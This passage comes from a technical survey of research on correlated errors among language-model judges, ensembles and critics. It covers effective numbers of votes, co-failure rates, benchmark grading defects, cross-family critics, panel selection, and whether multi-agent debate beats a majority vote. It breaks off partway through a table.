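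**Effective votes.** A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation into a number of independent voters. Suppose each of *n* judges has an error record with variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of the panel's average is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

(*nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*) / *n*² = *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

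*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Judges | Calculation with *r* = 0.391 | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 / 1.782 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 / 2.564 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 / 4.128 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 1 / 0.391 | 2.56 |

Going from three judges to nine adds half a vote, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would add less than another half. Reducing the correlation to *r* = 0.20 would do more, making nine judges worth 3.5 votes. The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is not true of these judges, but a method without that assumption gave nearly the same result (2.16).

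Repeated answers from one model are even less independent than answers from different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models making Fermi estimates, rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Errors from different models correlated at 0.591, making 30 models equivalent to 1.65 independent votes. Repeated answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and 30 of them were equivalent to a median of 1.08 independent votes.

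**Accuracy lost to correlated errors.** The effective number of votes describes how much the panel's average varies, but does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Kohli estimated the loss in accuracy separately by simulating judges that made the same kinds of errors as the real ones, equally often, but independently. The simulated judges could also do worse on items where people disagreed more, so that shared difficulty would not count as a lack of independence. Kohli repeated the analysis on three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two responses.

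| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main test, the vote fell 22 points short of the prediction. It still beat the average judge's score of about 67.5% by 4.5 points, so voting is useful when there is no answer key to show which judge is best.

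Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94, and the vote's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Giving the more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on the main test by only 0.2 points, while removing any one of six judges raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

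Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Kohli used the same formula to estimate that groups of human annotators were worth 5.79 votes on the main test, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. The human groups had ten members and the model panel nine, which makes little difference. A bigger concern is that Kohli simulated the groups by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled annotations. This treats people as interchangeable and cannot show how any particular ten would have done across all the items. The answer key came from the same pool of people, which also favours the human groups. Human groups are probably more diverse than this panel, but how much more is uncertain.

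*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) offers a more direct but small comparison, in which three models and two people classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from school mathematics tutoring. On kappa, which corrects for chance much as CAPA does, the models agreed with one another at 0.755 to 0.781, but with the human consensus at only 0.524 to 0.597. The two people had agreed with each other at about 0.59 before settling their differences. The models therefore matched the consensus about as well as the two people had first matched each other, but the agreement among the models alone would have made them look far more reliable.

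### When every model is wrong

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions that every model in a panel gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains why β limits the accuracy of any method that returns one member's answer. Such methods include a majority vote, a judge that picks the best answer, and a router that sends each question to one model. If every member is wrong, the returned answer is wrong too, so none of these methods can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. A selector that always picked a right answer when some member had given one would reach that limit exactly.

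In the example, A and B are both wrong on 17 questions, so no rule for choosing between their answers can score above 83%. Each model scores 70% alone, so choosing between them can add at most 13 points.

A debate can exceed the accuracy limit set by its first answers, because critics that revise may write an answer no model has given yet. In an arithmetic problem from Du and colleagues, the debate reached the correct answer even though all three first answers were wrong. When critics can revise, the limit depends on the answers after the last round.

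The average correlation between models' errors does not determine their co-failure rate, which is how often all of them get the same question wrong. Chen proves this with three models whose co-failure rate can be 0 or 1/4, even though the correlation between every pair is the same in both cases. The table shows how this can happen with four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Wrong in panel X | Wrong in panel Y |
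|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both panels, each model is wrong on two of the four questions and each pair is wrong together on one, as expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between any two models' errors within a panel is therefore zero. But in panel X at least one model is right on every question, while in panel Y all the models are wrong on one question.

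A majority vote reverses the ranking of the two panels, because it is right on only one question in panel X and on three in panel Y. A low co-failure rate means that a right answer is usually available, but a vote may still fail to pick it.

### An audit that removed the shared mistakes

The panel in Chen's June 2026 paper had 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open-weight models. All of them appeared to miss the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, which the paper reported as a co-failure rate of 5.2%.

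The project's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), corrected this in September. An audit had traced 16 of the 17 failures to grading defects and the other to a truncated answer. Some of the reference answers, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", were in a form the grading program could not match to any response. After the correction, every model was wrong on 0 of the 330 questions. The best single model now scores 98.8%, up from 83.6% in the June paper, so combining models could add at most 1.2 points.

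The audit also left no questions that every model failed in a harder set of competition mathematics, the AIME, multiple-choice GPQA or competitive programming. Every model still failed one of 124 MMLU-Pro questions, which human reviewers found ambiguous. The June paper had also reported that every model failed 10 of 79 GPQA science questions without seeing the answer options, but most of those ten made no sense without the options. At least one model correctly answered each of the 54 questions that did make sense without them, although every model fails four of these if an answer counts as correct only when all five AI graders accept it.

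These zeros are for the full panel of 67 models. Adding a model cannot raise the co-failure rate, so a panel of only three of them would probably fail together more often. Even for the full panel, 0 of 330 is consistent with a true rate of about 1%.

The correction also affects the error correlation, because a faulty answer key looks like a mistake that every model shares. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of questions, and on the rest two models each make independent errors 5% of the time. Both models appear to be wrong on every question with a faulty key. Their measured error rates are then 9.75%, they appear to fail together on 5.24% of questions, and their measured error correlation is 0.49. That is higher than the average among Kohli's judges, even though the two models share real mistakes only by chance.

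The distortion is worst for accurate models, since faulty questions make up more of their apparent errors. This could partly explain why Kim and Goel found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues used MMLU-Pro to measure this trend, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors in the answer keys of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K get copied into newer benchmarks.

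Reading the questions that every model fails is the way to tell a shared mistake from a bad question. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. But 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22 of them fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label, so it is questionable to call all 51 mistakes. Disputed labels do not account for the overall correlation, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

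### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

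A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, better than 11 of them but worse than the top four. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote at the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have scored roughly 98%.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, 14.1 points above the vote. This gap is the panel's recoverable headroom, the share of questions on which some member has the right answer but the vote is wrong. Some of it may come from lucky guesses rather than knowledge, and no judge could reliably pick those out. With four options per question, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

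All the models got the same five questions wrong. Manrique and colleagues found that one question required a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. On the other two, the right answer was an option like "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more concrete one. Those two errors look most like a real shared weakness.

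The researchers also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Strong models from different companies clustered together, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers took this as a sign that ability matters more than model family. But they used raw agreement, which rises with accuracy. Even if the models' errors were independent, Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of the questions, and Opus and Sonnet on only 70%, so we can't tell from the clusters alone which pair shares more mistakes.

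## Does choosing different families remove enough shared error to matter?

Choosing models from different families makes their mistakes less alike, but in the most direct test this removed at most about one percentage point of shared error. The number of errors that two models both miss depends on how similar their mistakes are and how often each model is wrong, so a less similar critic that makes more mistakes can leave a user no better off.

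### How often two models accept the same false claim

When two models judge a set of false claims, their false agreement is the share of those claims that both accept. A check that relies on disagreement between them will miss these claims.

Gorbett and colleagues calculate false agreement from the two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors on those claims have correlation *r*, rearranging the formula for error correlation gives

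False agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If both models accept 20% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, false agreement is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%. The table shows how false agreement changes with the correlation or the error rates.

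| Generator's error rate | Critic's error rate | Correlation | False agreement | Generator's errors that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| 15% | 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% | 54% |
| 20% | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% | 59% |
| 20% | 26% | 0.26 | 9.8% | 51% |

Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. But someone choosing a critic often already has a generator, so the fourth row, which improves only the critic, is a fairer comparison. Its result is almost the same as the second row's, so at these error rates the drop in correlation helps about as much as lowering the critic's error rate by five points. In the last row, the less correlated critic accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%, which cancels the whole benefit.

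False agreement also can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. If a critic accepts only 3% of false claims, the rate of false agreement is at most 3%, whichever family the critic comes from.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-J families. The claims came from five datasets and included short statements of fact, answers to questions that invite misconceptions, and statements about whether a review was positive.

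To compare families, the researchers trained probes rather than using the models' written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the same data.

| Probe and pairs compared | Correlation within families | Correlation across families | False agreement within families | False agreement across families |
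|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, all pairs | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, all pairs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Mass-mean, three families | 0.36 | 0.30 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, three families | 0.42 | 0.38 | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but false agreement fell with one probe and rose slightly with the other. The rise was not statistically significant and probably came from the choice of models. The study included only one OLMo model and one GPT-J model, so these appeared only in cross-family pairs, and both were less accurate than average. The last two rows leave them out. False agreement then no longer rises, but the benefit is still under one point with mass-mean probes and zero with logistic ones. Among models of similar size, neither the lower correlation nor the one-point gain was statistically significant,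 although this left only 72 results to compare.

Individual pairs differed far more than this, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors was a poor way to find a good pair. On the short factual statements, that pair had false agreement of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, it had 12.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best pair. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

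Accuracy also explains why probes did better than the models' own yes-or-no answers. After the researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. Most of this difference came from the part due to the two error rates, which was 9.3% for the answers and 5.4% for the probes. The part due to correlation was similar, at 4.0% for the answers and 3.7% for the probes.

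This is good evidence that a lower correlation need not mean much less shared error, but weaker evidence about the size of the family effect in a debate. That is because the researchers trained the probes on labelled claims and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offer it, whereas a critic in a debate usually reasons before giving a verdict.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

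Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that gives a minimum for false agreement without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask models about each one separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they share the error of accepting the false one.

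Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and in ten of them both accept the false claim. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. These six can be detected with the test, so false agreement must be at least 6%. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Their answers are consistent, so without an answer key these pairs look the same as pairs where both models are right. More unlabelled claims would not help, because swapping which claim is true would make right answers wrong without changing the test results.

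Using the models' yes-or-no answers, adjusted for their tendency to say yes, the test found 78% of shared errors on the short factual statements but only 30% to 45% on three other datasets. It finds the smallest share when models are consistent, and people are most likely to choose consistent models as critics. A high score is therefore a reason to reject a pair of models, but a low score is only weak evidence that they share few errors. The test also fails if a claim and its carelessly written opposite are both true or both false.

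### Why a critic from another family can still help

These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that checking across families usually brought larger gains than checking within a family, but the tasks differed. Lu's critic read a solution that the generator had written, while Gorbett's two models judged claims that neither had written, so there was no familiar chain of reasoning to sway the critic. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output, but they did not test this.

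The advantage in Lu's study was also clearest in comparison with self-checking. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found a similar pattern when models solved problems independently. Errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). Most of the drop came from using a second model, and using a different family lowered the correlation by only another 0.05.

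The exact values of Liu's three correlations are less certain than their order. The panel's vote scored 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, which is surprisingly low for these models. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been cut short or unreadable to the grading program, which could raise all three correlations.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested changing the model family in a role closer to that of a reviewing critic. They used four open-weight models from three families to check 300 real-world claims against prepared evidence. In one procedure, two agents propose quotations that support or contradict a claim, and an auditor judges what each quotation establishes without seeing which agent proposed it. A program then works out a verdict or gives none.

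The result depended heavily on which model was the auditor and hardly at all on which models proposed the quotations. But using an auditor from another family, in the same size class, did not make the verdicts more reliable or more independent of a single judge that read the same evidence. Across the set-ups, 77% to 81% of the verdicts were correct. The shared evidence may partly explain why changing the auditor's family did not help.

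Family is also an imperfect guide to similarity, as the DeepSeek–Qwen pairs in Lu's study show. If differences in behavior are what matter, it makes sense to measure them directly.

### Measuring how differently two models write

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes one such measure. It needs no answer key because it compares how models write in response to open-ended prompts. Tieman and Markou collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 prompts, then compared each pair of models in four steps.

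1. **Compress the responses.** A compression program shrinks text by exploiting patterns that repeat. The researchers compress one response from each model separately, then join the two and compress them together. If the responses have patterns in common, the joined text shrinks more.
2. **Turn the sizes into a distance.** They subtract the smaller separate size from the joint size and divide by the larger separate size. If each response compresses to 400 bytes and the two together to 640, the distance is (640 − 400)/400, or 0.6. Two responses with nothing in common would take 800 bytes and have a distance of 1, while identical responses would have a distance near 0.
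3. **Shuffle and repeat.** They scramble the characters within each response and calculate the distance again. The scrambled text has the same length and the same characters, but no order.
4. **Remove what the shuffled text explains.** They use the shuffled distances to predict the real ones and keep the difference. A positive score means that two models' responses differ more in their order and structure than their length and characters would predict.

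The shuffling is necessary. Without it, pairs with a greater compression distance shared slightly *more* wrong answers, perhaps because the raw distance partly reflects vocabulary and formatting.

Tieman and Markou then tested whether the score predicted shared mistakes on ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, and corrected that rate for chance.

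A simple correlation between the two measures could be misleading, because strong models might both write alike and share mistakes on the hardest questions. The score would then be an indirect measure of strength. The researchers therefore controlled for a pair's average accuracy, the gap between the two models' accuracies, and how similar their responses were in meaning. In effect, they tested whether, among pairs that are equally capable and express equally similar ideas, those that write more differently share fewer wrong answers.

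It did on all ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.22, a small effect that accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. The correlation shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used stronger models to measure similarity of meaning, but it was still statistically significant. Similarity of meaning was a weaker guide, with little or no relationship to shared mistakes when only accuracy was held fixed.

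The researchers next picked the 200 most diverse panels, by their measure, from all 501,942 possible panels of five models. They compared these with random panels of similar accuracy. Each panel gave an answer only if at least three members agreed.

| Per 100 questions | Most diverse panels | Random panels of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
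| No majority | 16.1 | 15.7 |

The diverse panels gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than the random panels, and fewer on every benchmark. The 38 models came from 20 providers, so most of the random panels probably contained several families. If so, the score captured useful differences that mixing providers alone would miss.

The reduction was uneven, though. On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they reached a majority less often. When four members had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered.

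Even the diverse panels did worse than their best member, which answered 84.7% of questions correctly. Part of that gap comes from counting "no majority" as a failure, but taking the most common answer instead still gave only 78.1%. Someone with enough labelled questions to identify the best model would have done better using that model alone. The score is most useful when no such questions are available.

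Tieman and Markou also tried PhyloLM, an existing method that infers how closely models are related from the first few characters of their responses. PhyloLM's distances had almost no relationship with shared mistakes across 30 of the models. This is only weak evidence that ancestry matters little, because PhyloLM may have measured these models' ancestry badly. It works best on models that continue a piece of text, whereas these were chat models, whose first characters are often just the opening of a reply.

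The experiment tested voting on questions with fixed answers, and no model saw another's response. Panels chosen this way might start a debate with fewer shared errors, but the experiment does not show whether their members would still differ after exchanging answers.

### Choosing members that work well together

With labelled questions from the intended task, a user can measure accuracy and shared errors directly. Both matter when choosing a panel. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, for true-or-false questions, the best panel would consist of the most accurate models if their errors were independent. Choosing a weaker model can therefore improve the panel only when errors are correlated.

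Choosing accurate models seems to improve a team more than choosing models that differ from each other. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) chose teams of three from 11 open-weight models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The selection method favors models that are accurate, make errors on different questions, and assign different probabilities to the answer options. On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, random teams averaged 71.9%, teams chosen for accuracy alone averaged 74.7% (2.8 points higher), and teams chosen on all three measures averaged 75.5% (another 0.8 points). All 11 models came from different developers, so even the random teams were mixed.

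Which members a panel needs also depends on how it produces its final answer. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study panels in which several generators pass their answers and reasoning to one summariser, a revising critic that writes the final answer. They argue that the generators should complement the summariser as well as one another, and give an artificial example in which the usual selection rules fail.

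In the example, each question has a yes-or-no answer, and the summariser has a clue of its own. Generators C and D are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Generators A and B are no more accurate than coin tosses, and they usually agree. The correct answer is yes exactly when either one or all three of A's answer, B's answer and the summariser's clue are yes. The summariser is therefore always right with A and B, but right at most 90% of the time with any other pair. Choosing a pair for accuracy, for disagreement, or for how much its answers reveal about the correct answer would select C and D in each case.

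Real models are unlikely to complement each other so neatly, so Zhang and colleagues also tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B. Pairing each model with five prompts gave 40 possible generators. The researchers used 400 labelled questions to choose five generators, then measured the summariser's accuracy on other questions. AIME here is a set of about 1,600 competition problems converted to multiple choice, and CLadder tests reasoning about cause and effect.

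| What the summariser received | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 responses, shortened to fit | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |
| The five most accurate generators | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| Five reasonably accurate generators that disagreed most | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Five chosen by testing them with the summariser | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| Five whose answers best predicted the truth together | 61.1% | 76.2% | 75.5% |

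Choosing generators for accuracy did badly on AIME, and choosing them for disagreement did badly on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues explain this by counting how many of the five responses were right on each question. Several prompts for one strong model tend to be right or wrong together, so the summariser often gets five correct responses or none. Generators chosen for disagreement more often give it two or three correct responses, which helps if it can pick out a correct answer that only a minority gave, but not if it needs a clear majority to get the answer right.

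Testing generators with the summariser was the most dependable way to choose them, but it took 16,000 summariser calls. Choosing them by how well their answers predicted the truth took none, since it used only answers already collected. On AIME, giving the summariser all 40 responses worked as well as the 16,000-call search, so selection there reduced the amount of text to read but did not improve accuracy. The researchers also told the models not to reason step by step, so the gaps could be smaller with current reasoning models.

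A labelled test can be much simpler for a single generator and critic. The user can count how many of the generator's wrong answers each candidate critic accepts and how many of its correct answers each rejects. These counts reflect both the critic's accuracy and its overlap with the generator, so the user doesn't need to estimate their correlation separately. If a critic accepts 40% of 200 wrong answers, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a test of this size can't separate two critics a few points apart. It can still rule out a critic that accepts most of the generator's mistakes, even if that critic comes from another family.

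## Why can a debate do no better than a vote on the first answers?

A debate does no better than a vote if its agents treat one another's answers as votes and move towards whichever answer is common, right or wrong. The debate then adds no information that a vote on the first answers hasn't already used. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proved a version of this, and later papers have looked for conditions where real models do better.

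### Agents that only count

Choi and colleagues give each agent a tally for every possible answer. An agent with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After each exchange, it adds one to the tally of every answer it has read, including its own last answer, whatever the reasoning behind it. It then answers again from the new tallies.

Under these rules, an agent's chance of being right is a martingale, meaning a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. Each bet raises or lowers it, but the average change is zero.

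Suppose three agents all start with a tally of 3 to 2 for the right answer, so each has a 60% chance of being right. In round 0 they give from zero to three right answers in total, and all three then add the same answers to their tallies.

| Right answers in round 0 | Probability | New tally, right to wrong | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 to 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 to 4 | 50.0% |
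| 2 | 43.2% | 5 to 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 to 2 | 75.0% |

Weighting each new chance by its probability gives 60%, the same chance the agents started with. This holds in general. Suppose an agent's tally adds up to *A*, its chance of being right is *p*, and it reads *n* answers from agents with the same chance. On average, *np* of those answers will be right, so the agent's expected new chance is (*Ap* + *np*)/(*A* + *n*), which equals *p*.

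The theorem is about the average agent, not the vote. In this example, a vote on the round 0 answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one exchange is right 64.2% of the time. The vote gets slightly worse because the agents have all read the same three answers and so make more of their mistakes together. If each agent were initially right 40% of the time instead, the exchange would raise the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.8%. So the theorem doesn't rule out debate improving the vote, but the gain here is tiny and comes only when the vote is usually wrong.

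The proof requires each agent's chance of being right to equal the average among the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition, but three copies arranged in a line may not. Suppose the middle agent reads all three, while each outer agent reads only itself and the middle one. Each starts with a tally of 1 to 1, and only the first agent is right in round 0. Their chances of being right become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's 40% now differs from the three agents' average of 38.3%, so its expected chance will change in the next exchange.

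The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that it therefore doesn't cover open-ended writing, where a judge scores quality instead of counting answers. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and counting the responses in each group. In their small test on 30 news articles, the best summary's overlap with a reference summary changed little over three exchanges.

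### Debate against a vote on five answers

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and among five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on seven tests, including arithmetic, GSM8K, two parts of MMLU and common-sense questions. The table gives average accuracy when every agent reads every other agent's responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
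| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate with two exchanges | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate with five exchanges | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote won with five model calls, while the shorter debate, with two exchanges, took 15. But with Qwen, the vote's whole lead over that debate came from arithmetic (99% against 76%) and GSM8K (94.0% against 88.7%). On the other five tests, the debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote led even on those five, by 1.4 points. With three GPT-4 agents and one exchange, debate and voting were within about a point of each other on all four tests.

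The reported evidence for the martingale is that the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from the first exchange to the fifth on most tests. However, those figures leave out round 0, the answers given before any exchange. A lone Qwen agent scored 81.4% on arithmetic, while the debating agents averaged 54.0% after one exchange. On GSM8K, the scores were 87.1% and 77.4%. The theory predicts no change on average, so it fits the later exchanges better than the first, which seems to have lowered accuracy.

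Some of that harm may come from grading. The researchers capped answers at 512 tokens, and a program had to find the final answer in each response. They compared two ways of extracting the final answer on GSM8K. With their own method, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. With the method from Du and colleagues' original debate study, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. The choice of method reverses the result, which casts some doubt on early reports that debate beats voting.

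Choi and colleagues also tried to steer debates towards correct answers. In one version, an agent that found the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised the Qwen panel's average to 82.9% after five exchanges, but it requires the answer key. Two practical substitutes use the majority answer instead, with agents either keeping an answer that matches it or copying it 30% of the time. After two exchanges, both reached about 76%, compared with about 73% for ordinary debate, but they were still slightly below the plain vote. They seem to prevent some of the accuracy loss from debating but add little accuracy themselves.

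### Why copies of one model echo the majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe the pull of the majority differently. In their model, an agent infers a "concept" behind the question, roughly a way of understanding it, and answers accordingly. Other agents' messages serve as further evidence about which concept is correct. The weight an agent gives to a concept θ, after reading the question *x* and messages *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, is proportional to

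P(θ) × P(*x* | θ) × P(*z*₁ | θ) × … × P(*z*ₙ | θ)

The first two terms give the agent's odds without debate, and the others come from its peers' messages. Because the terms multiply, repeated messages quickly outweigh the first two. Suppose an agent's own odds are 4 to 1 for the right concept, and each mistaken message is twice as likely under the wrong concept as under the right one. Two such messages make the odds even, and a third makes the wrong concept twice as likely as the right one. If all three messages come from copies of the same model that made the same mistake, the agent counts that mistake three times.

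Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that an exchange changes their leading concept approaches zero. They also prove that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. In one of their examples, every model confuses West Virginia with Virginia in a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads", so nothing prompts an agent to object. The result about identical agents is a limit, so it gives no maximum number of copies.

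In one experiment, models saw 11 answers, and the number supporting a chosen answer varied. The more often an answer appeared, the more likely the models were to repeat it. On MMLU the chosen answer was always option A, so the models were responding to how often it appeared and not only to its merit.

The researchers propose three changes to what agents read before each exchange:

1. **Quality pruning** keeps the half of the responses whose text is closest in meaning to the question.
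2. **Diversity pruning** keeps the responses that differ most from one another.
3. **Misconception refutation** asks a model to list the errors in each remaining response and correct them with as few changes as possible.

With six copies of GPT-3.5 and ten rounds, all three changes together raised accuracy over ordinary debate from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic. Refutation alone reached 92% on arithmetic. With Llama-3-8B, refutation alone raised arithmetic accuracy from 33% to 49%, while all three changes together reached 48%.

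Estornell and Liu report that diversity pruning by itself lowered MMLU accuracy for all four models they tested, including from 65% to 58% for Mistral-7B. An answer may be common because it is right, so removing repetition can remove good evidence. They compared their method with a single model and with ordinary debate but not with a majority vote, so the results don't show that their version of debate beats voting.

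### Adding a pull towards the truth

In the three-agent example, a small bias toward right answers is enough for debate to improve on the first vote. If agents add two to the tally for each right answer they read and one for each wrong answer, their expected chance of being right rises from 60% to 66.3% after one exchange, and the vote's accuracy rises from 64.8% to 72.4%. The agents don't need to know which answer is right, as long as right answers are more persuasive on average.

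Several papers propose a source for this extra weight. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the debate to the tally and shows that expected accuracy rises if training makes those critiques favour the truth. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents state their confidence and give more weight to confident peers. This helps only if confidence tracks accuracy, so they train the models to report it honestly and to use it.

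Zhu and colleagues also start the debate with as many different answers as possible, which makes it more likely that one of them is right. Their proof assumes that more distinct answers never reduce the chance of success. That assumption fails if agents only count how many others gave each answer. If six of ten sampled answers are right and the other four are all different, choosing five distinct answers leaves one right answer and four wrong ones. The method can help only if agents recognise the right answer. Zhu and colleagues report that their two changes beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions.

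Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that debate beats a vote under certain conditions, as *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) explains. Their paper, *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, studies models that judge other models' work and notes that a majority vote can fail even when individual agents are right. This doesn't contradict Choi's theorem, because the two proofs make different assumptions about how agents update. Which theorem applies depends on how real models respond to the reasoning they read.

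### Recoverable headroom and the gain from debate

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat Choi's result as a boundary case. They argue that a debate beats a vote when a right answer is present on the panel but outvoted, and the agents can recognise it.

Let *H* be the headroom in the round 0 answers and *V* the accuracy of a vote on them. A debate can then change the result in three ways:

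- It recovers a share *R* of the headroom questions.
- It finds a new right answer on a share *I* of the questions where no agent had one.
- It damages a share *L* of the questions the vote had right.

Every question belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the debate's gain over the vote is

Gain = *HR* + (1 − *V* − *H*)*I* − *VL*

Suppose the vote is right on 75% of questions and the headroom is 10%, leaving 15% on which no agent is right.

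| Group of questions | Share of all questions | Result of the debate | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer present but outvoted | 10% | Recovers 40% | +4.00 points |
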